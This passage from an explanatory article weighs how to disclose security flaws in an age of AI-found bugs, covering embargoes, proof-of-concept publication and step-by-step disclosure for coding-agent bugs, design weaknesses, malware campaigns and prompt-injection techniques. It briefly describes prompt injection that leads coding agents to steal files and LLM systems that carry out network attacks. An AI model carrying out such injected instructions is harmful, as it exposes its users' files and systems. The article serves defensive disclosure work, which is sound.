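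Stanley gave practical reasons for handling reports in public. His teams were receiving so many that they were breaking embargoes by accident. Developers were also pasting secret reports into public AI services to get help with fixes. He also argued that working in the open would let many more people help.

Jacob Bachmeyer added that keeping a flaw secret takes work and can delay the patch. He suggested that maintainers might do better to end the embargo and fix the flaw quickly if several people report it. Another contributor, Tim Shephard, wanted shorter periods of exposure and more effort to remove weak code before anyone attacked it. Maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several programs that run the internet's address system seemed to share Stanley's view.

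Greg Dahlman was among those who argued for keeping embargoes. He thought it mattered whether somebody had found a flaw with a small model on a home computer or Anthropic had spent tens of thousands of dollars looking for it. He also argued that AI was making flaws cheaper to find without lowering the cost of fixing them as much. In his view, ending embargoes would cause more interruptions without speeding up repairs.

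Some of Stanley's colleagues were less worried about leaks through AI services. They said new data took about six months to get into a model, which is longer than his projects' 90-day maximum. Business contracts may also forbid training on a customer's data, although Stanley doubted that every provider would comply.

The company ROI AI warned that public reports help attackers and put maintainers under more time pressure. It said reading engineers' public descriptions of flaws was one of its most effective ways to find things to investigate. Bachmeyer suspected he was arguing with a marketing bot, but the point is still good.

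Dahlman's distinction seems the most useful. A long embargo makes little sense for a flaw that a free tool finds in minutes, but a flaw that took weeks of expensive searching is more likely to stay secret. It is hard to tell which kind a flaw is, especially as models get cheaper. Stanley ended with a modest compromise, which was to keep advising colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary, and to be careful with public AI services during one.

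### Publishing proof-of-concept code

Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 argues for publication in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. He begins with an example that seems to count against him, in which attackers used a published proof of concept for a flaw called React2Shell to target more than 50 organizations within hours in December 2025. He also concedes that public code lets unskilled people run attacks they don't understand.

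McKee still favors publishing. He argues that capable attackers will write their own exploit if the flaw is valuable enough, and that defenders can't test whether their protections work without public code. He adds that AI can now turn a proof of concept into detection rules within seconds.

This shows what is possible more than what usually happens, since Shoaib and colleagues found that the wait for rules is typically three weeks. McKee's argument about capable attackers also has little relevance to a small company that would otherwise have faced only unskilled ones. But much of what he wants for defenders doesn't require giving everyone the code at once, and he ends by calling for a middle ground himself.

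Academic researchers mostly publish too. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 15 experimental systems that use language models to carry out attacks. The systems' developers discussed ethics for 13 and released the code or other materials for 10. Their most common justification was that defenders needed to prepare.

Supporters of releasing code argued that other scientists need it to check results and build on them. They also worried that restrictions would mostly affect law-abiding people, since criminals can get similar tools elsewhere. Fang and colleagues disagreed and withheld their prompt.

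Happe and Cito lean toward openness, but they aren't neutral because they helped write three of the papers and released everything in each case. They also found that researchers sometimes play down the danger of their own work. For example, one paper reported complete success in 5 of 10 simulated networks, but its ethics section said the system could do only limited harm. Only three papers gave specific advice on detecting or fixing such attacks. Happe and Cito recommend including this advice where possible, which seems useful whether or not researchers release the code.

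A proof of concept can also help before publication. *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, from the Austrian university JKU, argues that AI tools should send working code with every report so that maintainers can run it to check whether the flaw is real. This matters more when AI produces hundreds of reports, some of them wrong. The argument supports giving the code to the maintainer but doesn't require publishing it.

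### Ways to publish less

Researchers can withhold some details from the public or share them with only a few people, but either choice deprives developers of information they could use.

| Option | What developers get | What it costs them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | An advisory now and full details later | They can't easily test their protection during the wait |
| Redaction | An explanation without the working attack | They can't reproduce the flaw or fully check the claim |
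| Indicators only | Names of malicious plugins, file fingerprints and server addresses | They may miss a copy with new names or addresses |
| Access for vetted defenders | Protection from companies that have the full details | They depend on those companies and can't check the details themselves |

Delaying publication is most useful while many people are still installing a patch. It does little for a design weakness that nobody is going to fix. Redaction works best when the missing part is hard to reconstruct. It would have achieved little for the Marimo flaw, because exploiting it took almost no code.

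Indicators suit live campaigns because developers can use them to check their machines without learning how to build the malware, but attackers also learn from them what to change.

Vetted access avoids some of these problems, but somebody has to decide who gets access. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* described how OpenAI, PHP's maintainers and companies including Cloudflare prepared protections before disclosing critical flaws in PHP. The security companies Calif and Wiz had independently found one of the flaws, so keeping it secret longer would have been risky. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since proposed a plan in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

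Project Glasswing shows that access to findings can be too narrow. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, regulators objected that most financial supervisors couldn't see the findings. Tech Brew reports that Anthropic relaxed the confidentiality agreements its partners had requested, so that the partners could share more with other defenders. Restricted sharing would rarely include individual developers, so they would still need a public advisory.

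### Steps for a fixable bug

For a bug in a coding agent, a researcher can take these steps:

1. **Test in private.** A public test can give the attack away, as in the Cline case.
2. **Report it with working code and a publication date.** The code lets the vendor confirm the bug quickly, and the date gives it a reason to act. Somewhere between 30 and 90 days would fit current practice.
3. **Bring in a coordinator if nobody answers.** Anthropic will soon do this after 15 days. CERT/CC may have better contacts, and it has its own deadline.
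4. **Test the fix, then publish an advisory.** Users need to know which versions are safe and what to do if they can't update. Testing first reduces the risk of recommending a patch that doesn't work.
5. **Release the exploit code later, if at all.** A wait of about 30 days after the patch would match Anthropic's new policy.

If attackers are already using the bug, seven days is a better default than 90. Users may need a warning even sooner if they can protect themselves by turning something off.

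### Steps for a design weakness

The researcher should still report a design weakness privately, since the vendor may agree to change it. It helps to ask whether the vendor considers the behavior a flaw and plans to fix it. If the answer is no, the researcher can end the embargo. If the vendor doesn't reply, the original deadline can still apply.

Researchers can have difficulty finding the right contact for a report. Anthropic's policy for outside researchers excludes tests of its models and problems with the content of prompts and responses. It directs "jailbreaks" and similar safety concerns to a separate contact. A researcher who finds a prompt injection that leads to stolen files may need to report both the model's behavior and the software's failure to contain it.

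A public article should explain which ordinary action is dangerous and which setting reduces the risk. It can usually leave out a ready-made attack, because users don't need one to change a setting. The argument for including more is that a vendor may dismiss a vague warning, as Cursor dismissed a detailed private report. The publisher could show a video of the attack or let an independent expert confirm it, though a video can also give attackers clues.

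Including the vendor's explanation is also fair. CERT/CC publishes vendors' statements even when it disagrees with them, which lets readers judge whether the vendor is protecting a useful feature or avoiding work.

### Steps for a live campaign

When malware is already in a registry, the researcher should first send the registry the plugin's name and a complete sample. Code-hosting sites need the same information to look for copies. If the malware also exploits a bug in an agent, the agent's vendor needs to know immediately.

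Developers who have already installed a malicious plugin need a public warning within hours or days. It should name the plugin, explain how to remove it, and list which passwords or tokens to replace. The order of these steps matters if the malware does something destructive when a victim revokes a token, as Shai-Hulud can.

Publishing early may alert the attackers, but removing the plugin alerts them anyway. Full samples can go to registries and scanner companies, and other researchers can apply for them. This is slower for independent researchers, but it avoids giving every reader a copy of the malware.

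### Steps for a general technique

A researcher who finds a technique that affects many products first has to work out whom to tell. Under its policy for its own findings, Anthropic aims to notify every affected maintainer before publishing. CERT/CC can help with this and sometimes shares information early with outside experts or critical infrastructure operators. But every additional recipient could leak the information, so a long embargo becomes less realistic as more people are told.

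An embargo has little value for familiar kinds of prompt injection. For a new method that works reliably against many agents, the researcher could give test cases to the main agent vendors and model developers, agree with them on a publication date, and then publish the general idea with advice on detecting it. Withholding the exact wording of the attack would make copying slightly harder, although an attacker with a good model might soon recreate it.

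Project Zero has made exceptions to allow extra time before disclosure, including for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of many computer processors. A similar exception could make sense for an attack technique against coding agents if vendors are actively building a defense, but it would be harder to justify if they were only waiting for someone else to solve the problem.
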